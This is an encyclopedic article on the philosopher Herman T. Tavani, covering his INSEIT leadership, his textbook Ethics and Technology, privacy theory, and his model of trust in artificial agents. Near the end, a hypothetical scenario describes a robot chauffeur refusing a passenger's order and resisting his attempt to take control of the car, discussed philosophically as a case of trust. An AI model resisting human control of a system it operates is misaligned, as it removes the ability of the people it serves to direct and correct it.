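# Herman T. Tavani: career in computer ethics and writings on artificial agents

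## Education, teaching at Rivier University and leadership of INSEIT

Herman T. Tavani is an American philosopher and professor emeritus at Rivier University in Nashua, New Hampshire, where he has taught since 1980. He works in computer ethics, the branch of applied ethics that studies the moral questions computing raises. He wrote the textbook *Ethics and Technology*, probably his best-known work among students, and co-edited a handbook of the field. He also helped found the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT) and later led it. His writings on robots and other artificial agents ask whether people can trust them and whether some of them deserve moral consideration.

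### Computer ethics and machine ethics

The questions of computer ethics are older than the discipline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, explored many of them in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) and two other books. His topics included unemployment, security, the responsibilities of computer professionals and robot ethics, though he apparently did not see himself as creating a new branch of ethics.

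Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he published in 1966. It matched patterns in a user's typed sentences and replied somewhat as a psychotherapist would, and he was shocked that people confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates deciding from choosing, a distinction that INSEIT's *Weizenbaum Award* summarises. Deciding is computation that can ultimately be programmed, while choosing takes judgement. Someone who hands a decision to a computer has therefore already made a choice based on their own values, and other people will live with the results.

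Tavani also calls computer ethics "cyberethics" or "ICT (information and communication technology) ethics". Much of it concerns what people do to one another with computers, as when a company sells its customers' records. Machine ethics studies whether and how machines can act morally, and how people should relate to machines that might. Its basic term is "artificial agent", meaning a program or robot that can act, often on a person's behalf, such as a program that buys and sells shares without its owner approving each trade.

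A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and that others can hold to account for it. An artificial agent that met this standard would be an artificial moral agent. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Most adults are both. An infant is only a moral patient, since cruelty wrongs the child but nobody can sensibly blame it for crying at night. So showing that a robot could never be to blame for anything would not settle whether anyone could wrong it.

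### Education and academic posts

Tavani earned his B.A. and M.A. at West Chester University in Pennsylvania, where he taught his first philosophy class in September 1971. He then earned his doctorate at Temple University in Philadelphia, in 1978 according to his INSEIT member page, *Tavani T. Herman*. He also taught at Temple, Boston College and several other institutions. He writes on *Professor Herman Tavani's Home Page*, which he last updated in March 2023, that he has taught philosophy for more than half a century.

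He spent most of that time at Rivier, which was a college when he arrived and later became a university. He chaired its philosophy department for many years and directed its Liberal Studies Program. He retired from full-time teaching in 2011 and continued to teach part-time as an emeritus professor. Rivier University's *Dr. Herman T. Tavani* lists courses in his specialty (Computer Ethics; Philosophy and Computers; and Technology, Values, and Society) as well as more general courses, including an introduction to critical reasoning, theories of ethics, contemporary moral issues and a first-year seminar.

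Two outside appointments shaped Tavani's research. He was a visiting scholar and associate research fellow at Dartmouth College, also in New Hampshire, where James Moor worked. Moor was one of the leading philosophers of computing and Tavani's predecessor as president of INSEIT, and in 2017 Tavani spoke at a Dartmouth reception in honour of Moor's career. For more than twenty years Tavani was also a visiting scholar at Harvard's school of public health, where he worked on the ethics of environmental health. Public health overlaps with computer ethics because studies of the genetics of whole populations depend on large databases. The usual questions of computer ethics apply to them: who may search the records, what the search may reveal, and whether the people in the database agreed to it.

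Tavani's book *Ethics, Computing, and Genomics* (2006) came out of this combination of subjects. INSEIT's prize announcement, *2019 Weizenbaum award* (2019), credits the book with helping to define a subfield on ethical issues where computing meets genetics, and Tavani with bringing the topics of privacy and data mining to conferences on population genomics and environmental health. He continued with the theme in a 2013 chapter on DNA databanks and informed consent, which he wrote with Maria Bottis, a Greek scholar of information law.

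His earliest contribution to computer ethics was a comprehensive bibliography of the field, published in 1996. He updated it in instalments, first in the magazine *Computers and Society* (1995 to 2002) and then in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* (1999 to 2013). In a prize announcement, INSEIT said this work helped to establish computer ethics as a distinct discipline in the mid-1990s. The claim is plausible, even allowing for the generosity of prize announcements, because the field's literature was scattered across philosophy, law and computer science, and somebody had to find it before anyone could teach it.

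### The founding of INSEIT

INSEIT is a small non-profit association that promotes scholarship, education and debate on the ethics of information technology. According to its statement of aims, it addresses normative questions (what people ought to do) about a technology's design, distribution, use and effects, and about the institutions that grow up around it. Its main activity is a conference series, Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE), which meets roughly every two years and alternates between Europe and the United States. Topics in the 2009 call for papers included surveillance, spam, search engines, the digital divide, virtual ownership, military uses of computing, and artificial agents.

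Jeroen van den Hoven, a Dutch philosopher, founded both the CEPE conference, which first met in 1997, and the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, whose first issue appeared in 1999. According to INSEIT's *History*, the society grew out of these two projects. At the CEPE meeting in London in December 1998, van den Hoven, the philosopher Deborah Johnson and a few others proposed an organisation linked to both. They planned to draft a charter at CEPE 2000. Everyone at that conference could vote on the resolution, and it passed. The society held elections that autumn, and its first board took office on 1 January 2001 with Johnson as president. This is why some accounts date INSEIT to 2000 and others to 2001.

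Tavani co-chaired CEPE 2000, and in December of that year he announced the society's formation in *Ethics and Information Technology*, where he had been book review editor from the start. In February 2001 Johnson, with the board's approval, appointed him and Richard Spinello as the first co-directors. (INSEIT and Tavani elsewhere call the post "executive director" or "co-executive director".) He also edited the society's newsletter, according to *Herman T. Tavani*, an undated biography from the Information Resources Management Association (IRMA). He and Spinello served as co-directors until 2006, when Elizabeth Buchanan and Kat Henderson succeeded them.

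INSEIT's pages give different locations for the founding vote. The history places CEPE 2000 at Dartmouth in July, while *CEPE Conferences*, a list of past meetings, places it at Boston College from 25 to 27 June. Dartmouth seems more likely because the history describes the plan to meet there in some detail. The Boston College entry may confuse the meeting with CEPE 2003, which was held there and which Tavani again co-chaired.

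### President of the society

Tavani became INSEIT's third president in 2008, after Johnson and Moor. The society gives two dates for the end of his term. INSEIT's *Executive Board* lists him for 2008 to 2011 and his successor, Charles Ess, from 2012, but the 2019 prize announcement gives 2008 to 2012. The first version is probably right, because it comes from a complete list in which each term ends the year before the next begins, and 2012 may be the year Tavani handed over.

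Tavani was president of INSEIT by the summer of 2008, when he signed the president's letter in its newsletter and reported two new ventures. One was a fellows programme, which took effect that July and paired young researchers with senior scholars. Each received a stipend, and the pairs were to work towards publication.

Two of the first four fellows, master's students at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, studied online privacy and informed consent in internet research. Antonino Vaccaro, a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether there are ethical grounds for net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. Mariarosaria Taddeo, then a doctoral student at Padua, studied "e-trust", or trust in digital settings. She wanted to define it, determine its role in how distributed systems handle information and knowledge, and find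 out whether it helps ethical behaviour emerge in them. Tavani published on a related question three years later. He also mentored a doctoral student in the programme between 2009 and 2011.

The other venture was the INSEIT/Joseph Weizenbaum Award in Information and Computer Ethics. Wikipedia dates the award to 2008, and the newsletter supports this. Tavani writes there that the board had "recently approved" it, so the society created it during his presidency. Weizenbaum had died that March, and his family allowed the society to use his name. The society planned to honour one person every two years, beginning at CEPE 2009 in Corfu, for a significant contribution to the field through "research, service, and vision". Tavani co-chaired that conference with Bottis and Frances Grodzinsky, his frequent co-author, and as president he presented the first award to the philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum.

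### The Weizenbaum Award and other honours

Tavani received the award ten years later. INSEIT announced the decision in January 2019, and on 29 May he gave his address, "The State of ICT Ethics", to that year's CEPE conference at Old Dominion University in Norfolk, Virginia.

The award carries 500 dollars, and only members of the society can receive it. Nominations go to a committee made up of the president, one director and one member of the board. Of the ten people who had received it by 2025, five had sat on the six-member board of 2008 (Tavani, Luciano Floridi, Keith Miller, Philip Brey and Grodzinsky) and two more, Johnson and Moor, had been president before Tavani. Tavani served on the adjudication committee in 2015, the year the award went to Johnson, who had appointed him co-director fourteen years earlier. None of this suggests anything improper, since computer ethics was a small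 field and the people who ran its society were largely those who had built it. But while the award is evidence of Tavani's standing among those colleagues, a reader can infer little from it about his influence beyond them.

INSEIT gave three grounds: publications and research, service to professional societies and mentoring of young scholars, and the organising of conferences. Under conferences it counted the three CEPE meetings he co-chaired, four volumes of proceedings he co-edited, and ten special issues of journals that he helped to edit from CEPE papers. Under research it singled out his bibliographies, textbook, edited books and work on genomics. It did not mention his papers on trust in artificial agents or his 2018 article on social robots, so in 2019 his colleagues evidently valued him most for building the discipline.

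Tavani was also secretary/treasurer of the Special Interest Group on Computers and Society (SIGCAS), part of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large American society for computing professionals. He was bibliography editor and later associate editor of the group's quarterly, *Computers and Society*, and SIGCAS gave him its Outstanding Service Award in 2008. He was twice president of the Northern New England Philosophical Association, and INSEIT credits him with getting papers on computer ethics onto that association's conference programme. He also sat on the American Philosophical Association's committee on philosophy and computers, and on the steering committee of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy while that association was forming. In 2004 he received the John Brubaker Award for his scholarly writing.

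After his presidency ended, Tavani advised the society's directors informally for years. In July 2024, according to INSEIT (2024), he joined Bottis and Miller, by then director and president, on the committee that chose three fellows for 2024–2025 under the programme he had announced in 2008. Each award was 1,000 dollars. One fellow was to work on the ethics of using computation to find new uses for existing drugs, another on artificial intelligence that tailors content for education and tourism, and the third on the ethics of engineering and AI. The society's prize also continues. INSEIT's *Call for Nominations for the 2027 Weizenbaum Award* (2026) set a deadline of 15 September 2026, and the society plans to present the award in Turku, Finland, in May 2027.

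## The textbook, the Handbook and his view of computer ethics

### The Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics

By the mid-2000s computer ethics had a society, a journal and a regular conference, but most of its anthologies, including some Tavani had edited, covered only one part of the subject, such as privacy or professional conduct. Tavani and Kenneth Himma, a philosopher with a law degree who taught at Seattle Pacific University, then set out to cover the whole field in *The Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics* (2008). Its 27 chapters are by different specialists, who wrote all but one of them for the book. Each chapter covers the main positions on a topic, the objections to them and the author's own view.

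Deborah Johnson wrote the foreword. She thought the field was growing so fast that it might split into specialisms or merge into neighbouring subjects such as business ethics, and she welcomed the book because it "aims to keep the field whole".

The four opening chapters, on foundations, differ about how much new theory computer ethics needs. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, presents a new ethical theory called Information Ethics. Terrell Ward Bynum traces the subject back to Norbert Wiener. Jeroen van den Hoven sees no need for "cataclysmic re-conceptualizations" of ethics, but wants designers to build moral values into a technology early in its development. Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning describe a way of doing this, value sensitive design, and apply it to cases such as web browser cookies and informed consent.

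The other five parts cover property, privacy and security; the information professions; responsibility and risk; regulation; and access to computing. Tavani wrote the chapter on informational privacy and, with Himma, the preface and introduction. Many of the other contributors, including James Moor, Philip Brey, Frances Grodzinsky and Richard Spinello, were associated with INSEIT, so the book largely presents the field as its founders saw it. None of the 27 chapters is mainly about artificial intelligence or robots. Two years later, Floridi's *The Cambridge Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics* devoted a whole part to "artificial contexts", including a chapter on autonomous agents.

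*American Reference Books Annual* (March 2009) recommended Himma and Tavani's book to all academic libraries, and the library magazine *CHOICE* (October 2008) noted the chapters' consistent layout. Both comments come from a bookseller's listing, which is unlikely to quote unfavourable reviews.

### Ethics and Technology

The first edition of Tavani's textbook *Ethics and Technology*, published by Wiley, is dated 2004. The second followed in 2007, the fourth in late 2012 and the fifth, which seems to be the latest, in 2016. Wiley's German catalogue dates the book to February 2023 but gives the same edition number and ISBN as in 2016, so this is probably a reissue.

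Tavani's *Ethics and Technology* (2016) has twelve chapters. The first three teach students how to analyse a moral problem, and the next seven cover professional responsibility, privacy, security, crime, intellectual property, regulation, and the effects of computing on work and equality. In the last two, on newer technologies, Tavani considers whether some AI systems might deserve moral consideration and whether people could trust machines to make moral decisions. He also takes up these two questions in his papers on artificial agents. The fifth edition added material on Edward Snowden's leaks, big data and state-sponsored hacking, but came out years before AI chatbots were in wide use.

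Moor praised the book's range in his foreword, though he was hardly a neutral judge, since Tavani builds on his ideas throughout. Hannabuss (2008), a more independent judge, reviewed the second edition of *Ethics and Technology* for *Library Review*. He found it thought-provoking, liked its scenarios, and credited Tavani with keeping an ethics textbook from turning into a law textbook. He also warned teachers outside the United States that they would have to add material on their own countries' law. He wrote that ethical theories get "a quick but useful mention". Tavani, however, complains in the preface to the fifth edition that other textbooks introduce ethical theory briefly and then drop it, and he believes he has avoided this by using the theories in later chapters.

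### How the method works

Philosophers who study a disputed practice usually first identify the moral problem, then establish the facts and clarify the concepts, and finally apply moral theories to reach a position. Tavani starts from this standard method and adds ideas from Moor and Brey, according to *Introduction to Cyberethics* (McKinlay, 2017), a lecturer's summary of the textbook's opening chapter.

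Moor describes computers as "logically malleable", meaning people can program them to do an almost unlimited range of things, so they keep creating possibilities that no law or custom covers. He calls these gaps in the rules "policy vacuums". Filling one often means clearing up a "conceptual muddle" first. For instance, nobody could decide on fair rules for copying software without some idea of whether a program was more like a book or a machine.

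Brey worries that the standard method covers only how people use a technology and omits the values built into it. In his terms, a surveillance camera in plain view is morally "transparent", while a hidden one is "opaque". He therefore wants computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists to work together, starting by disclosing features that most users would never notice.

With these additions, and the rules of argument that Tavani teaches in his third chapter, the method runs roughly as follows:

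1. Identify the controversial practice, and disclose any hidden features of the technology that matter morally.
2. Establish the facts, clarify the concepts, and look for a policy vacuum.
3. Apply ethical theories to the problem and reach a position.
4. Test the argument for that position.

One of the textbook's scenarios concerns a credit union that uses data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections of records. In a similar case, a credit union might refuse a car loan to a woman who has never missed a payment, because its software has found that people with her spending habits often default.

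The refusal is a visible practice, but the software behind it is opaque. It has put her into a group she has never heard of, and it may take a computer scientist to discover this. The facts to establish include how accurate the prediction is and what she agreed to when she opened her account. There is also a conceptual muddle, because it is unclear whether the software's conclusion that she is a bad risk counts as her personal information. She gave the credit union her records but not that conclusion. If privacy rules cover only what customers hand over, there is a policy vacuum for conclusions of this kind.

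Ethical theory comes next. A utilitarian, who judges a policy by its consequences, would weigh fewer bad loans and cheaper credit against the harm to reliable borrowers whom the software misjudges. Someone who starts from duties would object that the credit union is using a borrower's records for a purpose she never accepted. The credit union might reply that it collected the records lawfully and may therefore use them as it likes. That argument is invalid without a further premise, that an organisation may do anything with records it has lawfully collected, which few people would accept.

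People can follow every step of the method and still reach different answers. A student might conclude that the credit union may mine its records only if it tells members and lets them challenge the result, while a utilitarian who trusts the software might disagree. Tavani's partial remedy is Moor's "just consequentialism", which first rules out unjust policies and then compares the consequences of the rest. This narrows the disagreement, although people can still dispute what is unjust.

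### Does computing raise new moral problems?

The dispute over whether computing raises moral problems of a new kind began in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics at Old Dominion University, noticed that the cases in his course often changed when computers were involved. He thought computers sometimes created wholly new ethical problems. Johnson, then his colleague, replied that they only gave old problems a new twist. Maner later argued that some problems have no good comparison from before computers. Since people normally handle an unfamiliar case by comparing it with a familiar one, he said, these problems force them to find new values and principles.

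Tavani sides more with Johnson. McKinlay reports that he points to a fallacy in some arguments that computers raise unique ethical issues. Computers may have features that no earlier technology had, and their use raises ethical issues, but it does not follow that those issues are unique. For example, anonymity and the ease of reaching a victim make online bullying harder to stop, but it is wrong for the same reasons bullying has always been wrong.

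This objection defeats a bad argument for uniqueness but does not show that Maner's conclusion is false, because Maner relied on the missing comparisons and not merely on the novelty of the machines. Moor's work offers a better reply. People may fail to find a good comparison because their concepts are confused, and clearing up the confusion may help them recognize a familiar value.

In the preface to *Ethics and Technology*, Tavani calls many of the issues that new technologies raise "basically variations of existing ethical problems", such as problems of fairness, though he allows that some technologies do not at first seem to fit the usual categories. His own career offers some support for his view. New Hampshire Humanities' *Herman Tavani* advertises his public talk on AI chatbots with the question of what it means to be human in an age of AI. His textbook lists almost the same question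 among those people asked about the mainframe computers of the 1950s and 1960s.

Don Gotterbarn, a specialist in software engineering ethics, argued that computer ethics should cover only the responsibilities of computing professionals. He observed that the printing press and air travel transformed people's lives without producing their own fields of ethics. Tavani follows Moor in taking a wider view, on which computing deserves ethical study because it affects almost every part of life and keeps producing policy vacuums, whether or not any of the problems is unique.

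### Does it need a new ethical theory?

A related dispute, the "foundationalist debate", concerns whether the existing ethical theories are enough. Floridi has made the most ambitious case for a new one, Information Ethics, which starts from moral patients and extends moral concern to everything that exists. Spinello, reviewing *The Cambridge Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics*, quotes Floridi's description of it as an "ontocentric, patient-oriented, ecological macroethics". Tavani's chapter "The Foundationalist Debate in Computer Ethics" (2010) appeared in the same volume, which Floridi edited.

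Tavani is conservative about theory and more adventurous about method. A major aim of *Ethics and Technology* is to show how students can analyse emerging controversies "from the perspective of standard ethical concepts and theories", which are based on consequences, duties, contracts and character. The title of his 2012 article, "Computer Ethics as a Field of Applied Ethics: Core Questions and Future Directions", also suggests this conservatism, since applied ethics normally borrows its theories from moral philosophy. On method, he thinks the standard three-stage procedure is inadequate.

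This position is sensible for most of the textbook's subjects. A dispute over employee monitoring, for example, is about consent, fairness and harm, and the older theories are useful on all three. The position is harder to defend when the dispute is about who or what counts morally, because the standard theories give conflicting answers and nobody designed them with robots in mind. Tavani later drew on Hans Jonas, a philosopher who had called for a new ethics for the technological age.

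### Critical reasoning and AI

Tavani has continued to revise the method since the fifth edition. "Incorporating a Critical Reasoning Component into the ICT–Ethics Methodological Framework" makes reasoning a component of the method. He presented the paper as a keynote address at the CEPE conference in Turin in June 2017 and published it the same year. His textbook already had a chapter on reasoning, and he had published a short introduction to the subject in 2009.

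There is a good case for teaching students how to argue, since they can identify a problem and choose a theory correctly and still argue badly. The textbook's chapter covers common fallacies, including one specific to computing, the "virtuality fallacy". This is the argument that what happens in cyberspace is only virtual and so can have no real effects, even though people lose real money to online fraud.

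AI poses a different problem for the standard method, which begins with a practice, normally something that people do. Machine ethics shifts attention to "what machines do by themselves", a phrase Tavani quotes from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. In the credit union case, if a program worked out its own criteria for refusing loans, students would be looking for a human decision that perhaps nobody made.

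Tavani's response was "Expanding the ICT-Ethics Framework in an Era of AI" (2020). As the title indicates, he wants to enlarge the framework rather than replace it. Two lectures he gave by video link in November 2021, to universities in Bogotá and Arizona, suggest the direction of that expansion. One was about expanding the standard framework of applied ethics for emerging technologies, and the other about a "dynamic ethics framework".

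Tavani introduced dynamic ethics in the last chapter of the textbook, where he questions whether new technologies can rely on a model like ELSI, the programme on ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project. In a dynamic approach, ethical assessment continues as the technology changes. This suits AI because developers often alter a system after its release, so an assessment made beforehand can soon be out of date. The approach changes when people apply ethical theories more than which theories they apply, so it fits his conservative answer to the foundationalist debate.

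### Privacy and search engines

Tavani has written about privacy more often than any other practical subject. In his chapter for the Handbook, which he edited with Himma, he distinguishes four kinds of privacy: physical, decisional (freedom from interference in one's choices), psychological and informational. He then examines how cookies, data mining and radio-frequency tags affect the informational privacy of consumers, patients, employees and anyone whose location a device can reveal.

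He and Moor had developed their own account of privacy in 2001, the "restricted access/limited control" theory. They held that a person has privacy when something protects her from intrusion, interference and access to her information. This differs from control over information, because a woman who chooses to tell strangers everything about herself has exercised control but given up her privacy. Some control, such as the power to consent or to correct a record, still helps people manage their privacy.

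The theory also distinguishes privacy as a fact from privacy as a right, and *Ethics and Technology* has a scenario for each. In one, a woman alone on a public beach has privacy in fact, but a stranger who walks past does her no wrong. In the other, a stranger violates her right to privacy by looking through her bedroom window.

Tavani and Grodzinsky also applied Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity" to personal blogs in 2010 and to cloud computing in 2011. Nissenbaum argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it elsewhere can violate those norms even if it was never secret. For example, a patient's harmless remark to a doctor may be damaging in an employer's files. In 2018 Tavani examined the arguments over a "right to be forgotten", which lets people in the European Union have some personal information about them removed from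 the internet. The textbook's test case for this right is an arrest for underage drinking twenty years earlier.

Such disputes often involve search engines, because an old story does little harm if nobody can find it. Tavani wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry "Search Engines and Ethics" in 2012 and, according to Rivier University, revised it substantially in 2016 and 2020. Search engines also illustrate Brey's point about opaque technology, because users see the results of a search but easily forget that the company may keep a record of it.

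### Editing and reviewing

Tavani became book review editor of *Ethics and Information Technology* in 1998 and still held the post in March 2023. Like his bibliographies, the work involves keeping track of what other people publish. He has also edited special journal issues, including one on trust and privacy in 2011. In 2023 he and Jeff Buechner were preparing another on concepts of ethics and their application to AI.

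Tavani also reviews books. In 2011 he reviewed Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*, a book about teaching robots right from wrong, in *Minds and Machines* under the title "Can We Develop Artificial Agents Capable of Making Good Moral Decisions?" In 2012 he defended Nissenbaum's account of privacy in a review of her *Privacy in Context*.

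## How he came to write on artificial agents, and his account of trust in them

Before 2010 Tavani wrote mainly about privacy, genomics and computer ethics as a discipline. He seems to have come to artificial agents through the subject of trust, which several of his INSEIT colleagues had already taken up. This inference is based on the dates of talks and publications, since no explanation by Tavani himself has been found.

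Taddeo's INSEIT fellowship on e-trust began in 2008. In 2009, at the CEPE conference that Tavani co-chaired in Corfu, Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf gave a paper on developing artificial agents worthy of trust, subtitled "Would you buy a used car from this artificial agent?" The philosopher Judith Simon also spoke there on trustworthiness. Tavani co-edited a journal issue on trust in 2010, and in 2011 he and the philosopher Jeff Buechner, of Rutgers University–Newark, published "Trust and Multi-Agent Systems". They cited both Corfu papers and thanked Grodzinsky for her suggestions on a draft.

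Buechner and Tavani meant the paper to be the first of a series. Tavani wrote a chapter on autonomous systems in 2012, and returned to trust in a 2013 paper with Buechner and Simon and in a 2015 paper. He also kept up his older interests. The CEPE 2019 programme lists a talk by him and Grodzinsky on privacy and big data on the same day as his Weizenbaum address.

### Can a machine be a moral agent?

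According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* divides research on artificial moral agents into top-down approaches, which try to program ethical theories into robots, bottom-up approaches, which rely on learning or artificial evolution, and hybrids of the two. In his own 2011 review of the book, Tavani complained that Wallach and Allen set aside whether a machine could be a genuine moral agent at all, a question that keeps coming up in his work on trust.

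An engineer can reasonably set aside the question of whether a delivery robot is a genuine moral agent, because a robot that stops for pedestrians is useful either way. But the answer matters if the robot hits someone, because a genuine moral agent may bear some of the blame that would otherwise belong entirely to people.

Three of the philosophers who disagree about this had worked with Tavani on INSEIT or the Handbook. Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a system can be a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, can adapt, and does things that are morally good or bad. Johnson replied in 2006 that computers are "moral entities" but not moral agents, because they lack intentionality, meaning mental states of their own that are about something. Himma argued in 2009 that, to count as a moral agent, an artificial agent would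 have to give convincing evidence of several properties, including consciousness. A share-trading program might meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria, but it would fail Johnson's and Himma's.

Buechner and Tavani did not take a side on whether artificial agents are moral agents. They thought it enough that such agents can have an ethical impact, even if nobody can hold the agents themselves to account. Tavani relies instead on a weaker notion, functional autonomy. Roughly, a machine is functionally autonomous to the extent that it can act and decide without a person directing each step. This does not require free will, so he can discuss how far people should trust a machine without first settling whether it is a moral agent. However, his account of trust may not allow him to leave that question open.

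### The five conditions

Buechner and Tavani started from a theory of trust by the philosopher Richard Holton, who drew on P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson distinguished the attitude of a participant in a relationship, who can feel resentment or gratitude towards the other person, from the detached attitude of someone who merely explains and manages that person's behaviour. On Holton's account, trust belongs with the participant's attitude. Buechner and Tavani understandably found this hard to extend to artificial agents, since most people take the detached attitude to a program.

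Their own model has five conditions, which Buechner (2020), in *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, restates. A trusts B to do something when:

1. A has a normative expectation that B will do it.
2. B is responsible for doing it.
3. A is disposed to expect that B will do it responsibly.
4. A's expectation could turn out to be mistaken.
5. Once the other conditions hold, A develops a disposition to trust B.

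When A has a normative expectation of B, A regards B as owing something and can resent B for failing to provide it. Buechner contrasts this with expecting dough to rise in the oven. A baker may be annoyed when the dough stays flat, but resenting the dough would make no sense. The fifth condition makes trust a standing disposition, so A does not have to establish the other four again each time. In a separate paper, *Trust and Ecological Rationality in a Computing Context*, Buechner went further and argued that conserving resources is a necessary part of moral trust.

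The model uses two ideas from Margaret Urban Walker's book *Moral Repair* (2006) to cover trust in strangers and institutions. Default trust is trust in unnamed others who share a familiar setting. For instance, passengers on a subway platform who have never met trust one another to leave enough room. Everyone knows what is normal there and knows that the others know it, which makes the subway a "zone" of default trust. Diffuse default trust is directed at a whole institution. An airline passenger who gets dismal service may resent the airline without resenting any of its staff, because the passenger was trusting the airline itself.

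Buechner and Tavani argue that such zones can include artificial agents. According to Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020), one of their examples is an eBay auction. A similar purchase shows how the parts of the model fit together. Suppose a woman sends a buying program to an online marketplace to buy a second-hand camera. She tells it to spend no more than 200 dollars and to keep that limit secret. The seller's program negotiates with hers, and the marketplace's program holds her money until the camera arrives.

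She thinks her program owes it to her to keep her limit secret, and doing so is the program's job. She is disposed to expect it to do the job properly, though she could be wrong, and after a while she stops reading its messages. That seems to meet all five conditions. She knows nothing about the seller's program, but she has default trust that it will follow the marketplace's rules, as she would have in any trader there. Her trust in the marketplace as a whole is diffuse. If the camera never came and she got no refund, she would resent the company even if she could not tell which person or program was at fault.

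The second condition is the weak point, because "responsible" can mean two things. A pump is responsible for keeping a cellar dry in the sense that this is its function. If the condition requires only that, the buying program meets it, but so does the pump, and people don't resent pumps. If the condition requires moral responsibility, resentment makes sense, but only a moral agent can meet it, and Buechner and Tavani had declined to say whether any machine is one. Functional autonomy is not enough for moral responsibility, since a program can act without supervision and still not be answerable for what it does.

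### What the simulation adds

The 2011 paper also draws on *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, in which Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002) simulated software agents that had committed to a group and then received a better offer elsewhere. Buechner and Tavani thought ethicists could learn about commitment and trust from such data. A simulation can vary one factor, such as how much weight an agent gives its reputation, while holding others fixed, such as the number of tempting offers. Studies of people can rarely separate such factors as cleanly.

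In the standard set-up, 60 agents worked together for 52 simulated weeks. Each week a scheduler gave them 2,000 tasks worth between 5 and 100 units of income. The agents also received 600 outside offers worth between 100 and 195 units, each of which clashed with a task. An agent that took an offer had to "default" on its task. Another agent could take over the task if one was free; otherwise it went undone. The group shared the cost equally in both cases, but the cost was higher when the task went undone.

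Grosz and colleagues compared two policies for discouraging defaults. Under the first, agents with better records got the more valuable tasks. An agent's score for the following week was half its current score, minus 1 for each default that another agent covered and minus 5 for each that nobody covered. An agent with a clean record that had one default of each kind would drop to −6, then recover to −3 after a week without defaults. Under the second, an agent lost part of its pay on some tasks, depending mostly on its own record and slightly on the group's.

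Some agents also counted "brownie points", a private measure of how good a member of the group they had been. Each agent compared the value of defaulting with the value of keeping its commitment, using the formula

value = (1 − *b*) × income + *b* × brownie points,

where income includes an estimate of future income and *b* is the weight the agent gives to being a good member. Both quantities are scaled so that the better option counts as 1.

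The researchers averaged the results over 30 runs for each setting. When all the agents were alike, they earned most with a little conscience (*b* at 0.1) under the ranking policy and with none (*b* at zero) under the pay policy. In mixed groups under the ranking policy, agents with no conscience earned only slightly more than the others, because they kept the proceeds of their defaults while everyone shared the costs. Grosz and colleagues had wrongly predicted that a moderate number of offers would prevent this free-riding. But both kinds of agent earned more as the share of conscientious ones rose, and the researchers concluded that designers would have little incentive to build less responsible agents.

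This is useful evidence about how to make software agents keep their commitments, but it is weaker evidence about trust. No agent in the simulation resented another, and the agents kept their commitments mostly because they would otherwise lose income. Ryan repeats an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter about a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but he is not trustworthy. An agent with *b* at zero is in much the same position as that employer. Brownie points are closer to a moral motive, but they are a number the designers added to a formula, and under the pay policy the agents did best without them.

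### Four levels of trust

In Tavani (2015), in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, the "short answer" to whether people and artificial agents can have trust relationships is yes. The longer answer is that trust has levels, which he bases on Moor's classification of ethical agents. Moor distinguished four kinds:

- Ethical-impact agents are machines whose use has moral consequences, whatever their design. Even a watch can be one, if it gets a doctor to a patient on time.
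- Implicit ethical agents have safe or proper behaviour built into them. Tavani put the aircraft autopilot here in his review of *Moral Machines*.
- Explicit ethical agents can represent moral considerations and reason from them to a decision.
- Full ethical agents are like adult human beings, with consciousness, intentions and free will.

Wallach and Allen had used the same distinctions, according to Philosophy Now's *Moral Machines*. Tavani's contribution was to pair the four kinds loosely with four levels of trust and illustrate each level with a hypothetical scenario.

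The level also reflects how autonomous the artificial agent is, how much risk the person runs, and whether the two deal with each other directly or indirectly. These variables help because a machine's sophistication is a poor guide on its own. In the camera purchase, the woman deals directly with her buying program and only indirectly with the program that holds her money. The second program may be much simpler, but she stands to lose more if it fails.

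In one of the scenarios, which Ryan describes, a self-driving car has a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani imagines ordering Johnny to drive through a red light because his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Johnny refuses because his job is to protect the passengers, and he resists when Tavani tries to take control of the car. Tavani feels let down but accepts that it would be unfair to say Johnny had betrayed him, because Johnny's programming left him no freedom to do otherwise. He suggests that he may have trusted Johnny more than was warranted.

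This is a sensible thing to say about Johnny, but it creates a problem for the model. The first condition requires an expectation whose failure the truster can resent. If resenting Johnny would be unfair, it is doubtful that Tavani was entitled to expect anything of him in that sense. The levels could still guide how far people should depend on different machines, but they would then measure something other than trust as the five conditions define it.

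### Is it only reliance?

Ryan, a philosopher then at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, thinks that it is. He mainly criticises the guidelines for "trustworthy AI" that a European Commission expert group published in 2019, but he also criticises Buechner and Tavani directly. He accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does, but he considers this reliance rather than trust. Trust, in his view, also requires that the trusted party could betray the truster, and that it acts from goodwill or from a sense of what it ought to do. He argues that AI has no feelings, and so no goodwill, and that nobody can hold it responsible for breaking a commitment.

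Ryan also objects that if a passenger trusts the airline and not its individual staff, then an eBay customer likewise trusts eBay and not its software. The customer relies on the software, and if it causes harm, the people who built or ran it have broken the customer's trust. His practical worry is about spreading responsibility over a network of people and artificial agents, as Buechner and Tavani do. A car manufacturer would be glad to leave some of the blame for a crash with the car, and nobody would be held responsible for that share.

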